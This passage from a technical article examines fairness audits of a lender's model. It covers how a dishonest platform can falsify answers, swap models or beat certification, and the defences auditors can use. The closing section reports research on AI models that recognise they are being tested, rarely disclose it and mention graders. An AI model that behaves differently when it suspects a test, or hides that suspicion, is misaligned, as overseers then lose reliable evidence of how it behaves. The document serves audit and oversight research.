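Whether this affects a real lender depends on how flexible its models are. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three datasets, with about 500 settings in all. They measured flexibility by giving the people in a dataset random labels and checking how well the best model in the class could reproduce them, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). They then queried a random 10% of each dataset and calculated the parity diameter.

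The diameter rose with flexibility. On AdultIncome, a census dataset, and StudentPerf, which records school results, the most flexible tree models had diameters close to the maximum. Linear models and perceptrons had diameters near zero on the two larger datasets, but not on StudentPerf, which has only 395 people. On COMPAS, no model scored above 0.2 for flexibility, and the diameters stayed smaller.

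On COMPAS and AdultIncome, the settings that predicted best on new data had low flexibility and a diameter near zero. An honest lender that only wants accurate predictions would probably choose such a model. A random batch of 10% would then be enough to prevent a harmful swap, and an adaptive auditor would have little to gain.

Adaptive querying helps most when a model is too flexible to audit with a random batch but not flexible enough to fit anything. A dishonest lender can often avoid an effective audit by choosing a model outside that range, with little loss of accuracy. In most cases, switching from the most accurate setting to the hardest one to audit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on StudentPerf.

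### How well-aimed queries limit a swap

The bound by Verma and colleagues seems to conflict with the result that aiming queries is useless. In the lender example with 4,000 applicants, a swap can widen the gap by about 0.77 after 400 random queries. If the auditor instead queries only people whose decisions the lender could change to widen the gap, a swap can widen it by at most 0.65.

Both results are correct because they measure different things. Suppose the auditor uses its 400 queries on 200 people the lender refused in group A and 200 it approved in group B. The lender can then raise the gap to at most 0.80, but can also lower it to −1 by refusing everyone in group A and approving everyone in group B, so the diameter is still 1.8. Choosing queries well only shifts the range of possible gaps, which is useful to an auditor who worries about harm to one group but not the other.

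Aim is less useful still if the same queries have to measure the gap. Verma and colleagues analyse an auditor who queries equally many people from each group and whose sample must show a gap within α of the true one. With α = 0.05, their formula says that a swap can widen the lender's gap by at least

(1,700 − 200 × 1.20) / 2,000 = 0.73

where 1,700 is the number of people whose decisions could widen the gap. However, this assumes that only the size of the gap in the sample has to be right, and the auditor reaches 0.73 with a sample that appears to favour group B by 0.20. If the sample also has to show the correct direction, the best possible figure is 0.76, almost the same as for random queries.

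In experiments, Verma and colleagues compared random queries with a method that picks people close to the decision boundary. For logistic regression on COMPAS, both methods left the platform very little room with more than about 50 queries. On StudentPerf, the targeted method did better than random sampling, especially against a small neural network. To use the targeted method, an auditor needs to know where the model's boundary is or how confident the model is, which an outside auditor would first have to learn.

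### Linear models in the worst case, and comparisons between groups

The saving of d × log(1/ε) depends on the population. Suppose applicants in group A fall into 100 equally common types that lie on a circle when plotted by income and age. A straight line can separate any one type from all the others, so the lender could be approving nobody or exactly one type. Each refusal rules out only one type, so an auditor may have to try all 100, and adaptive querying saves nothing.

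The star number is the largest number of inputs for which this can happen, and it is infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features. Ajarra and Basu conclude in their paper on bias probes that, in the worst case, reconstructing a linear model with adaptive queries is no better than learning it from random ones. But the circle is difficult only because approvals are so rare. Once the auditor knows one approved type and one refused type, it can find both ends of the approved arc by repeated halving. A lender that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other is unlike the worst case because its approvals are common.

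Ajarra and Basu propose that the auditor learn only how the model treats the groups relative to each other. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns the difference between the decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1 for two groups. The platform never reveals the individual decisions, which makes it harder for the auditor to copy the model. Their algorithm draws pairs at random and queries a pair only if the candidate models that fit the earlier answers disagree about it.

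They prove that comparisons avoid the worst case for at least one audit problem, but comparisons don't always avoid it. In the circle example, the auditor still has to find the one approved type, and pairing each applicant with someone from group B doesn't reveal where it is. An auditor could get the result of any comparison from two ordinary queries, by submitting both people and subtracting one answer from the other, so any saving comes from needing to learn less about the model.

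With honest answers and a linear model on COMPAS, the new algorithm's error was about 0.00002, and that of Yan and Zhang's method was 0.00005. Both errors are far below any tolerance a regulator is likely to set, so on data like this the choice between the methods should depend on confidentiality and on how each performs when answers are false.

### What one false answer can do

All the savings so far assume that the platform answers truthfully. Suppose the lender's real cutoff is 600, but it recognises that the first applicant, who scores 512, was sent by the auditor, and approves the application when it should refuse it. The auditor concludes that the cutoff is below 512 and tries 256, 384, 448 and so on. The lender truthfully refuses all of them, and after ten queries the auditor reports a cutoff between 511 and 512.

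Nothing in the record looks wrong, because a lender with a cutoff just below 512 would have given the same ten answers. If the gap is 0.15 at a cutoff of 600 and 0.05 at 512, the lender passes by flipping one answer, whereas it had to flip 20 in the random batch of 400. It can do this without knowing the later queries.

In the batch of 1,023 scores, a single false approval at 512 would stand out between the refusals at 511 and 513. To fake the lower cutoff, the lender would have to falsely approve all 89 scores from 512 to 600. The ten-query search is efficient because no query repeats what the auditor already knows, but for the same reason the auditor can't detect a false answer by comparing it with the others.

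The same problem affects any method that discards a model after one contradiction. If the auditor is lucky, later answers will contradict every model in the class. But that doesn't prove the lender lied, because its model may not belong to the class the auditor assumed.

### What it costs to tolerate lies

Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s as a game of twenty questions with a liar. *Coping with errors in binary search procedures* (Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, 1980) shows how many questions it takes to find a number when up to E of the answers may be false.

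For each value, the questioner counts how many answers would have to be false if that value were correct, and discards the value only when the count exceeds E. With at most one lie and q questions left, a value with no contradictions gets a weight of q + 1, because the lie could still come at any of the q questions or not at all. A value with one contradiction gets a weight of 1. The best question splits the total weight as evenly as possible. With 1,024 values and 14 questions, the starting weight is 1,024 × 15 = 15,360, which is just below 2¹⁴ = 16,384. With 13 questions, the starting weight is too large to reach 1 in 13 halvings, so 14 is the minimum.

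The bounds that Rivest and colleagues prove give these figures for the cutoff search.

| False answers allowed | Queries to find one of 1,024 cutoffs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 or 15 |
| 2 | 18 to 20 |
| 3 | 21 to 24 |
| 20 | 66 to 86 |

Each extra lie adds about three to five queries. Long (1992), in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, proved that the total grows in proportion to log n + E, where n is the number of possible values and E is the number of lies. The proportional increase is smaller for longer searches. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007) finds one of a million values in 25 questions when one answer may be false, compared with 20 when all answers are true. Even with 20 lies allowed, an adaptive search for the cutoff needs far fewer queries than the batch of 1,023.

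The auditor can't reduce the number of queries below a minimum. *Lower bounds for finding the maximum and minimum elements with k lies* (2011) gives a simple proof that any search with up to k lies needs at least 2k + 1 questions, even if there are only two possible results. With 2k questions, the liar can answer k as if the first result were true and k as if the second were, so either could still be right. If the lender may lie 20 times, an auditor who sends 40 or fewer queries can't be sure of settling even a yes-or-no question about it.

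An auditor usually has no idea how many lies to expect. The search method that Disser and Kratsch (2017) describe in *Robust and adaptive search* doesn't depend on that number. It double-checks one in every c queries and needs

(1 + 1/c) × log₂ n + (2c + 2) × k

queries if there turn out to be k lies. With c = 1 and 1,024 cutoffs, that is 20 queries without lies and 100 with 20 lies. To be certain of the result, though, the auditor still has to assume some upper limit.

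If the liar may falsify a fixed share of the answers, adaptive questioning tolerates more lies than a batch does. *The entropy of lies* (2018), summarising work by Spencer and Winkler, reports that a questioner can still find the right value with up to a quarter of the answers false when all the questions are fixed in advance, and with any share below a third when the questions can adapt. These limits apply to a questioner who can ask any yes-or-no question, but they show that adapting isn't inherently fragile. The ten-query search fails because it has no spare queries.

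The comparison with twenty questions has two weaknesses. In the game, the questioner can ask the same thing again, and the liar uses up one of its lies each time it repeats a false answer. A lender can record what it told the auditor and repeat it at no extra risk, so the auditor has to send similar applicants instead of the same one, as Ajarra and Basu's algorithm for dishonest platforms does. For each answer it needs, it queries

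(2 / (1 − 2β)²) × ln(2N/δ)

similar cases. N is the number of answers it needs, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and β combines the chance of a false answer with the chance that a similar case honestly gets a different decision. For N = 100 and δ = 0.05, it needs 26 cases per answer if β is 0.1 and 415 if β is 0.4. The second figure means 41,500 queries in total, far more than the 1,500 or so that an honest random batch needs for an error of 0.05. Ajarra and Basu state that β is below one half whenever the chance of a false answer is, but this isn't always true. If 40% of answers are false and 20% of similar cases differ, β is 0.52 and the method has no guarantee.

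The other weakness is that the game limits the number of lies, but an audit may not. A search that tolerates 20 false answers can fail if the lender gives 21. A lender that recognises every query has little reason to stop at 20 unless the auditor can check some of the answers elsewhere.

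## Making a single batch harder to game

An auditor that has to send every query at once can still make it risky for the lender to lie. It can get some of the lender's true answers from another source, hide which answers count, or demand proof that every answer came from the same model. These protections work even if the lender recognises the batch.

### Canaries

The auditor can mix several canaries (queries whose true answers it already knows) into the batch, and a false answer to any of them exposes the lender. Godinot and colleagues, in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits*, give the chance of catching a platform this way as

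1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where m of the n answers are false, k is the number of canaries, and q is the chance that the platform can't tell a given canary from the other queries.

The lender falsifies 20 of 400 answers, so with q = 0.8 each canary has a 4% chance of exposing it.

| Canaries in the batch | Chance of catching the lender |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 74 | 95% |

A longer batch doesn't improve these odds, because the lender falsifies 5% of the answers whatever the length. The odds are worse in the unbalanced batch of 360 and 40 applicants, where the lender needs to flip only four answers and 20 canaries catch it only about 15% of the time.

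The formula treats every answer as equally likely to be false, but the lender gains only by flipping refusals in group B and approvals in group A. The honest file contains 230 of these. If the auditor picks all its canaries from them, 20 canaries catch the lender about 76% of the time instead of 56%. The auditor then has to leave the canaries out when it calculates the parity gap, because they would distort it.

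The hard part is getting the true answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest querying the platform's public API or asking crowd workers to label the cases. The public API gives the lender's own decision, but the lender can log all applications, look up everyone in the batch, and answer truthfully whenever it finds a match, which would bring q close to zero.

The auditor can avoid this problem by drawing the whole batch from people who have recently applied for a loan, then privately asking some of them what the lender decided. Everyone in the batch will then be in the lender's log, so the lender can't use the log to pick out the canaries. The decisions have to be recent because an honest lender may have updated its model since making older ones.

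Crowd workers can only give the answers they think are right, and an honest model will sometimes disagree with them. If the lender's honest model disagrees with 14% of their labels, at least one of 20 canaries will raise a false alarm in about 95% of audits. An auditor who uses crowd workers' labels therefore has to count the disagreements instead of reacting to a single one.

### Private labelled data

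*Robust ML Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, uses that count in the test described earlier, which compares the platform's answers with private labels, such as which borrowers repaid. In the paper, the auditor's prior is the set of models that stay within the permitted number of disagreements.

The test assumes that an honest platform's model always falls within the prior, and that at least one fair model does too. Without the second assumption, the auditor would know before the audit that no plausible platform could pass. But that assumption also means that a platform that knows the prior can cheat safely.

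If the labels leaked, the lender could lie and look more accurate than if it had answered honestly. Suppose its honest answers disagree with the labels in 56 of 400 cases, and 14 of those are people in group B whom it refused but who would have repaid. A lender that has seen the labels can use 14 of its 20 flips to correct these mistakes. The other six create new mistakes, so its disagreements fall from 56 to 48.

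Sending the batch shows the lender the applicants but not the labels, which record who repaid. If the applicants are the lender's own borrowers, though, the lender already knows the labels. To keep them secret, the auditor needs repayment records from other lenders, and these exist only for people who got a loan from some lender.

The auditor also has to decide how many disagreements with the labels to allow. In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, honest models disagreed with the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the task and the type of model. The researchers suggest setting the limit no lower than the error rate of the best current models, or training a set of models on the task to see what range of errors is normal.

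A limit set exactly at the best model's error rate is too strict. If the best known model is wrong 13% of the time and an honest lender's model is wrong 14% of the time, an auditor who sends enough queries will accuse the honest lender. Training a range of models to set the limit is safer, although a looser limit leaves more room for flips.

#### The formula for the chance of detection

The paper also gives a formula for how often the test catches a cheating platform. It treats the answers to n queries as a point in n-dimensional space. The plausible sets of answers form a ball of radius τ around the correct labels, and the fair ones form a flat surface at a distance δ from those labels. The platform moves its honest answers straight to the fair surface, and the auditor catches it if it lands outside the ball. If every honest model in the ball is equally likely, the chance of detection is

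1 − (1/W) × [∫₀^arccos(δ/τ) sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ) × (1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2)]

where W is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The published theorem has a minus sign between the two terms in square brackets, but its own proof leads to the plus sign used here.

If the correct labels are themselves fair, δ is zero and the auditor never catches anyone. If δ equals τ, the auditor catches every manipulation, but it would also accuse an honest platform with a fair model, because no fair set of answers lies inside the ball.

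Between these extremes, the formula greatly overstates the chance of catching the lender. Suppose the correct labels have a gap of 0.15 between the groups and the auditor allows 80 disagreements in 400. Then δ is 1.5, τ is about 8.9, and the formula gives a 99% chance of detection. Yet a lender with 56 honest disagreements can add its 20 flips without exceeding the limit.

The discrepancy comes from the assumption that all models in the ball are equally likely. In 400 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Under the formula, an honest lender is therefore almost always at the limit already, where a small change pushes it over. An auditor would do better to train several realistic models, apply fairness repair to their answers, and see how many the test detects.

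Even with a well-chosen limit, an auditor can't tell from the labels whether a lender has repaired its model for everyone or repaired only the audit file. Telling the difference requires evidence about real customers.

### Hiding the audit set in a larger file

Instead of gathering outside knowledge, the auditor can stop the lender from learning which answers it will use. Godinot and colleagues do this with private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an entry from someone else's database without revealing which entry it was. For the lender, their protocol would work like this:

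1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applicants. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or removals.
2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor an index of the table and a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the table's contents.
3. The auditor secretly draws 400 of the applicants at random. To fetch a decision, it sends an encrypted list of zeros with a single 1, which marks the column it wants.
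4. The lender multiplies its table by this list without decrypting it and sends back the encrypted result.
5. The auditor decrypts the result, reads off the decision, and checks that it matches the digest. Once it has all 400 decisions, it calculates the parity gap.

The lender has to label all 2,000 applicants before the auditor fetches any labels, and it never learns which 400 the auditor fetched. It also can't change its decisions partway through, because de Castro and Lee's (2024) retrieval scheme guarantees that all answers come from one fixed table, even if a dishonest server produced the digest.

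Retrieval is fast because the lender runs its model normally and the encrypted step is only a multiplication. Godinot and colleagues measured the time and data needed to retrieve one answer.

| Size of the table | Time per retrieval | Data sent per retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 128 KiB | 1.1 ms | 8 KiB |
| 128 MiB | 28 ms | 290 KiB |
| 1 GiB | 117 ms | 855 KiB |
| 8 GiB | 3.6 s | 2.4 MiB |

A yes-or-no decision takes a single bit, so even the smallest table could hold about a million applicants. Fetching 400 decisions from it takes less than half a second, excluding preparation. Rathee, Lee and Popa (2025) report in *Verifiable PIR with Small Client Storage* that the scheme requires the auditor to store more than 1 GiB for an 8 GiB table, which their own version cuts to 512 KiB. A lender audit is unlikely to need a table that large.

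The protocol may reveal more about the lender's model than the answers in the audit set, which Godinot and colleagues say are all the auditor learns. Multiplying the table by a list that marks one column produces that entire column, so the auditor can decrypt other applicants' decisions too. A lender worried about trade secrets would want a scheme that also hides the rest of the table.

### How much hiding the audit set helps

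With a hidden audit set, the lender has to make the whole candidate set look fair. Godinot and colleagues prove that it passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it optimally flips

m = ⌈(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min⌉

answers. Here d is the honest gap in the candidate set, ε is the tolerance, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the audit set and the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin that covers the luck of the draw.

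The theorem shows only that falsifying this many answers is enough for a dishonest platform to reach a given chance of passing, though the paper presents the number as a minimum. The margin comes from a worst-case bound, so a platform can often reach the same chance with fewer false answers.

The formula also stops making sense when the margin is larger than the tolerance. For a lender willing to accept a 5% risk of failing, the margin is 0.21 and the tolerance is 0.05. The formula gives 310 flips, although 150 would eliminate the gap and any more would open one in the other direction.

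The margin also exceeds the tolerance in all seven of the paper's experiments, where the platform tries to hide half of its gap and accepts a 20% risk of failing. The flip counts for the hidden audit set are therefore the number of flips needed to remove the whole gap. Five of the seven results are below.

| Dataset | Groups compared by | Flips, visible set | Flips, hidden set | 20 canaries catch it, visible set | 20 canaries catch it, hidden set |
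|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | Gender | 38 | 152 | 9% | 17% |
| Credit-card default | Education | 27 | 107 | 6% | 12% |
| COMPAS | Race | 39 | 156 | 37% | 60% |
| COMPAS | Gender | 20 | 79 | 21% | 37% |
| HateDay | Language | 7 | 26 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The platform makes four times as many flips in a file twice as long, so the share of false answers doubles and the chance of detection roughly doubles. The share doubles because the tolerance is set at half the gap, and removing the whole gap takes twice as many flips per person as removing half. In general, the share of false answers rises by a factor of |d| / (|d| − ε), which is 1.5 for the lender.

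A platform that calculated its odds more carefully would flip fewer answers. In the COMPAS audit by race, a normal approximation suggests that about 94 flips, not 156, give an 80% chance of passing. Twenty canaries would then catch the platform about 42% of the time, only slightly above the 37% for a visible audit set and well below the reported 60%.

Hiding the audit set still helps, mainly because the lender can no longer be sure of passing. The next table gives the lender's approximate odds when the auditor draws 400 applicants from a balanced candidate set of 2,000 and has 20 canaries with q = 0.8.

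| Audit set | False answers | Chance of passing on fairness | Chance that canaries catch it | Chance of passing uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 20 of 400 (5%) | 100% | 56% | 44% |
| Hidden | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 49% | 56% | 22% |
| Hidden | 125 of 2,000 (6.25%) | 67% | 64% | 24% |
| Hidden | 150 of 2,000 (7.5%) | 75% | 71% | 22% |

Hiding the audit set cuts the lender's chance of lying undetected from 44% to about 24% or less, whatever the lender does. But an honest lender with no gap would also fail a quarter of the time, because 400 applicants are too few for a tolerance of 0.05. With 4,000 drawn from 20,000, the honest lender would almost always pass. However, a dishonest lender that falsified about 6% of the answers would also have a 95% chance of passing on fairness, so the auditor would again have to rely on its canaries.

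Hiding the audit set also makes it harder for the lender to swap the model after the audit, a benefit the paper doesn't discuss. The lender doesn't know which 400 of the 2,000 queries are in the audit set, so the new model has to reproduce all 2,000 answers to be sure of avoiding detection. If it changes ten of them, there is an 89% chance that at least one was in the audit set, where the auditor could notice the change by asking again.

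Suppose the lender has 4,000 applicants and the candidate set is a random half of them. By the method Verma and colleagues use, a swap that leaves all 2,000 candidates' answers unchanged can widen the gap by about 0.43, compared with 0.77 after a visible random batch of 400. The 0.43 comes from applicants outside the candidate set, whom the protocol doesn't protect.

The lender also knows that everyone in the candidate set is part of an audit, so it can answer for all of them from a fairer model. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a stronger alternative, in which the lender runs its model on encrypted applicant data and never sees the queries. This usually takes far more computation and often requires changes to the model. Their simpler idea is to make the lender label the smaller group before it sees the larger one. The lender might then have to make its final corrections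 in the larger group, where each flipped label has less effect.

### Checking against a second source

An auditor can also pose as an ordinary applicant and submit some of the same applications through the lender's website. If the two sets of answers always agree when the lender is honest, a single mismatch proves manipulation. If 5% of the answers are false, 59 random checks would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one.

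The sources often don't match perfectly. A hiring company's audit API might have a field for gender, while its website accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the applicant's first name. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* (Garcia Bourrée et al.) calls a rule like this a consistency proxy and shows how to allow for its mistakes.

If the proxy is right with probability p, an honest platform produces a mismatch in 1 − p of the checks. If the platform falsifies a share γ of the answers, the mismatch rate becomes

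γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

because a false answer shows up when the proxy is right, and a true answer looks false when the proxy is wrong. The auditor counts the mismatches and suspects manipulation if there are more than an honest platform would produce in 95% of audits.

The auditor judges fairness separately, using only the official answers. A platform can therefore fail for being unfair, for lying, or for both, and a regulator may want to punish the two offenses differently.

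#### The reported 70% detection rate

The main experiment used census data on income. The platform's real model predicted a high income for women at 0.24 times the rate for men. To reach the required ratio of 0.8, the platform changed 32% of the negative predictions for women. The auditor guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. The paper reports that using 127 of the 750 queries in the total budget as cross-checks gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

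The paper's own formula gives a different figure. With 127 checks, an honest platform produces about seven mismatches on average and rarely more than 12. If 32% of the answers are false, the average rises to about 43, so the count would exceed 12 practically every time. A detection rate of 70% would mean that only about 6% of the answers were false. The difference may be partly because the 32% refers to women with negative predictions, while the checks may cover everyone. That would reduce the expected number of mismatches, but it isn't clear that the reduction would be large enough to explain the difference.

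In further simulations, the detection rate depended on how the platform cheated. The auditor caught the platform 80% of the time when it flipped answers at random, 57% when it raised women's scores, and 37% when it flipped answers only for the women who had come closest to a positive prediction. The formula doesn't capture these differences because it takes only the share of false answers into account. An auditor should therefore simulate the kind of cheating it expects before relying on 127 checks.

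#### How many false answers a platform needs

As printed, the formula that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give for the share of false answers that blinds an auditor with a single source is

γ₀ = (z × σ/√N) / (τ − 1/Y)

Here the numerator is the margin of error, τ is the required ratio of 0.8, and Y is the rate of favourable decisions in the advantaged group. Y is a probability, so 1/Y is at least 1, which makes the denominator, and therefore the result, negative.

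The mistake comes late in the derivation, and the earlier steps lead to a usable result. If the honest ratio is μ and the platform changes a share γ of the disadvantaged group's refusals to approvals, the ratio becomes μ(1 − γ) + γ/Y. Setting this equal to τ and ignoring sampling error gives

γ = (τ − μ) / (1/Y − μ)

For the lender, μ is 0.75 and Y is 0.60, so γ is about 5.5%. That is six of the 110 refusals in group B, which matches the number the lender must flip to pass the four-fifths rule. For the income experiment, the corrected formula gives the reported 32% if the model predicts a high income for about half of the men.

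The paper concludes that any manipulation large enough to fool an auditor with one source is detectable with two, but this is not true of a platform that was already close to passing. The lender's six flips are only 1.5% of its file, and 127 random checks with the same proxy would catch it about 12% of the time. Even if it made 20 flips, the checks would catch it only a little over half the time.

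#### Choosing which answers to check

The auditor can improve these odds by waiting for the official answers before choosing which ones to check. After 20 flips, the lender's file contains a combined total of 190 approvals in group B and refusals in group A, however the lender divides the flips between the groups. All 20 false answers are among these 190. If the auditor draws its 127 checks from them, it catches the lender about 95% of the time.

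The lender could keep the audit file and watch for the same applicants on its website. If it recognises one, it can repeat the false answer. The auditor should therefore spread the checks over time and change details that shouldn't affect the decision. If a person in the file has really applied, the auditor can ask them what the lender decided.

The auditor also needs an estimate, from a source other than the platform, of how often the sources disagree when nobody is cheating. Suppose the lender convinces the auditor that honest mismatches occur in 15% of checks instead of 5.8%. With 127 checks, the auditor would then tolerate 26 mismatches instead of 12, and 20 flips in the file would go undetected because they would produce only about 13 mismatches.

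Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend outside sources such as censuses and demographic surveys. An auditor can use these to estimate how often a first name indicates the right gender, but not how often a lender's website and audit API give different answers for innocent reasons, as TikTok's did. To estimate the second rate, the auditor might compare the website and API on applications that have nothing to do with fairness between the groups, where the lender has no reason to lie.

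*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* points out that defences based on prior knowledge or a second source also depend on the auditor being honest. A colluding employee at the audit firm could tell the lender which applicants are canaries, and the lender would then leave those answers unchanged.

### Detectors trained on false answers

An auditor with no second source might try to train a detector to recognise false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much such a detector can learn from different kinds of access. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, each on its own synthetic task, and simulated a dishonest company that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They chose the substitute input so that the model's prediction changed but its apparent confidence stayed about the same.

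The detector was a neural network that took one query and one response at a time and predicted whether the response was honest. Its training and test data came from different classifiers. The researchers measured its performance as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where guessing gives 0.50.

When the detector had access only to the prediction, it scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the model's raw score raised the detector's score by 0.08, averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model did little to improve the score further.

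The result of 0.50 fits the proof that an auditor can't detect a lie from the platform's answers alone. The detector also had no other information to use, because each classifier had a different random task and the detector couldn't learn what a sensible answer looks like. An auditor who knows something about lending could do better than chance by noticing implausible decisions.

With access to every layer, the increases bring the average score to about 0.69. If the suspicion scores for honest and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this score would catch a bit over a quarter of the false answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the honest ones. In the lender's file, it would flag about 38 honest answers and six false ones. The auditor could use these flags to choose which answers to check against a second source, but they aren't enough to accuse anyone.

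The hidden layers helped because the company processed a different input from the one the auditor sent, and that input left traces in the model's internal activity. A lender could avoid this by running the auditor's applicant through a fairer substitute model and handing over that model's hidden layers, which would match the query. The study didn't test this kind of cheating, so an auditor would still need to establish that the hidden layers come from the model customers use.

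### Proofs about a committed model

Cryptography can tie the answers to a particular model. The lender first publishes a commitment, which reveals nothing about the model but prevents the lender from later substituting a different one. The lender then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could prove, for example, that the committed model has a parity gap of at most 0.05 on the auditor's file, and it could no longer flip individual answers by hand.

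But if the lender sees the file before it commits, it can build a model that behaves well only on that file. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* demonstrates this with decision trees. For a fairness audit, a dishonest company gives each person in the audit file a random decision. It then adds slightly altered copies of each person, with decisions that depend only on the person's group, and trains a tree on the originals and copies together. In tests on three datasets, the parity gap was close to zero on the audit file and close to one on new people from the same population.

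The company trains this model correctly and can prove it, because the deception is in the training data. A similar attack produced a model that was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data. Six of the nine earlier certification methods examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable. Some allowed audits on public datasets, which a company can study in advance, and others didn't specify when the company sees the data.

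To prevent this, the lender commits to its model first. The auditor then draws a fresh random sample and reveals it, and the lender produces its proof last. This order suits a batch audit because the auditor only has to withhold the sample until it has the commitment. But the auditor can't reuse a revealed sample for a later model.

The proof covers only a sample, so the certificate needs a margin of error. When certifying accuracy, 10,000 examples give a margin of 0.02 with at most a 0.1% chance of either kind of mistake, and 40,000 give a margin of 0.01. The guarantee allows for twice the margin, so if the permitted error rate is 5% and the auditor uses 10,000 examples, a certified model could be wrong up to 9% of the time.

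The lender can also attach a proof to each customer's decision that it came from the certified model. This would prevent the lender from swapping models after the audit, as well as from giving false answers during it, if customers or someone acting for them check the proofs.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and model and proves that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data and model. Confidential-PROFITT lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the data.

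*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It favours trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which program they ran. An auditor can use one to confirm that a particular model took the test and that nobody altered the results, but the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer. A lender's decision tree is small enough for zero-knowledge proofs, and the main obstacle there is legal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that current regulation doesn't provide for such proofs.

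## Auditing language models: fixed test sets and adaptive auditors

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision. The auditor can still send 400 applications and calculate the parity gap. As before, the platform may recognise the auditor's account, traffic or prompts. The model itself may now also respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test, even if no one at the company intends it to.

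### What the platform sees and what the model sees

A platform can recognise a published test set by checking each incoming prompt against the list. It could send those prompts to a better model or train on them beforehand. The training can also happen by accident, because developers collect so much text from the web. Sending a published list slowly gives no protection, since the platform already has access to every item. A private list stays useful longer, but once the auditor has sent it through the platform's API, the platform may have a copy in its logs. An auditor who reuses the same private questions every year to keep results comparable has to assume that the platform knew them in every test after the first.

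When a model answers each prompt in a separate conversation, its answer to the 37th application depends on the text of that application and on chance, not on the other 399. Sending the applications over a year instead of an afternoon therefore doesn't make the model less likely to recognize tests from their text. If 30% of the applications look like tests when sent all at once, about 30% will on any other schedule.

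A platform can easily find matched pairs of applicants in a file, but a language model can't recognize an audit from the pairing because it sees only one half of each pair at a time. A single prompt can still reveal the audit if it looks artificial, for example because the applicant is implausible or the situation is too neat.

A model's input can include more than one query if the auditor puts several applications in one prompt, if the product has a memory that carries over between conversations, or if the queries are turns in the same conversation. An adaptive auditor who keeps probing within one conversation therefore gives the model more and more evidence of a test. Opening a new conversation for each probe avoids this if the product has no such memory.

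### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or in the model's internal activity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

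Anthropic's own audits use a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more.

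*Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, reports results from AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

| Model | What the figure counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Runs of one AISI test in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation | 96% | 凤凰网 |
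| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, according to internal readouts | 43% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Same | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 32% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests that the model identified correctly | 80% | IAPS |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness | 2.3% | IAPS |

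Of these rates, only the four from Anthropic's audits are comparable with one another. A model that briefly raises the possibility of a test and then ignores it would count towards the 96% but not the 43%. The rates also depend on how realistic each test is.

Developers' system cards, which report on a model's tests at release, often describe voiced suspicion only in relative terms. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 calls it significantly higher than in earlier models, while its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it in line with earlier models. The Mythos card also reports that, by the end of one phase of training, the model mentioned a grader in about 5% of episodes designed to teach good behaviour. In long coding tasks, it did so in most episodes even at the start of that phase.

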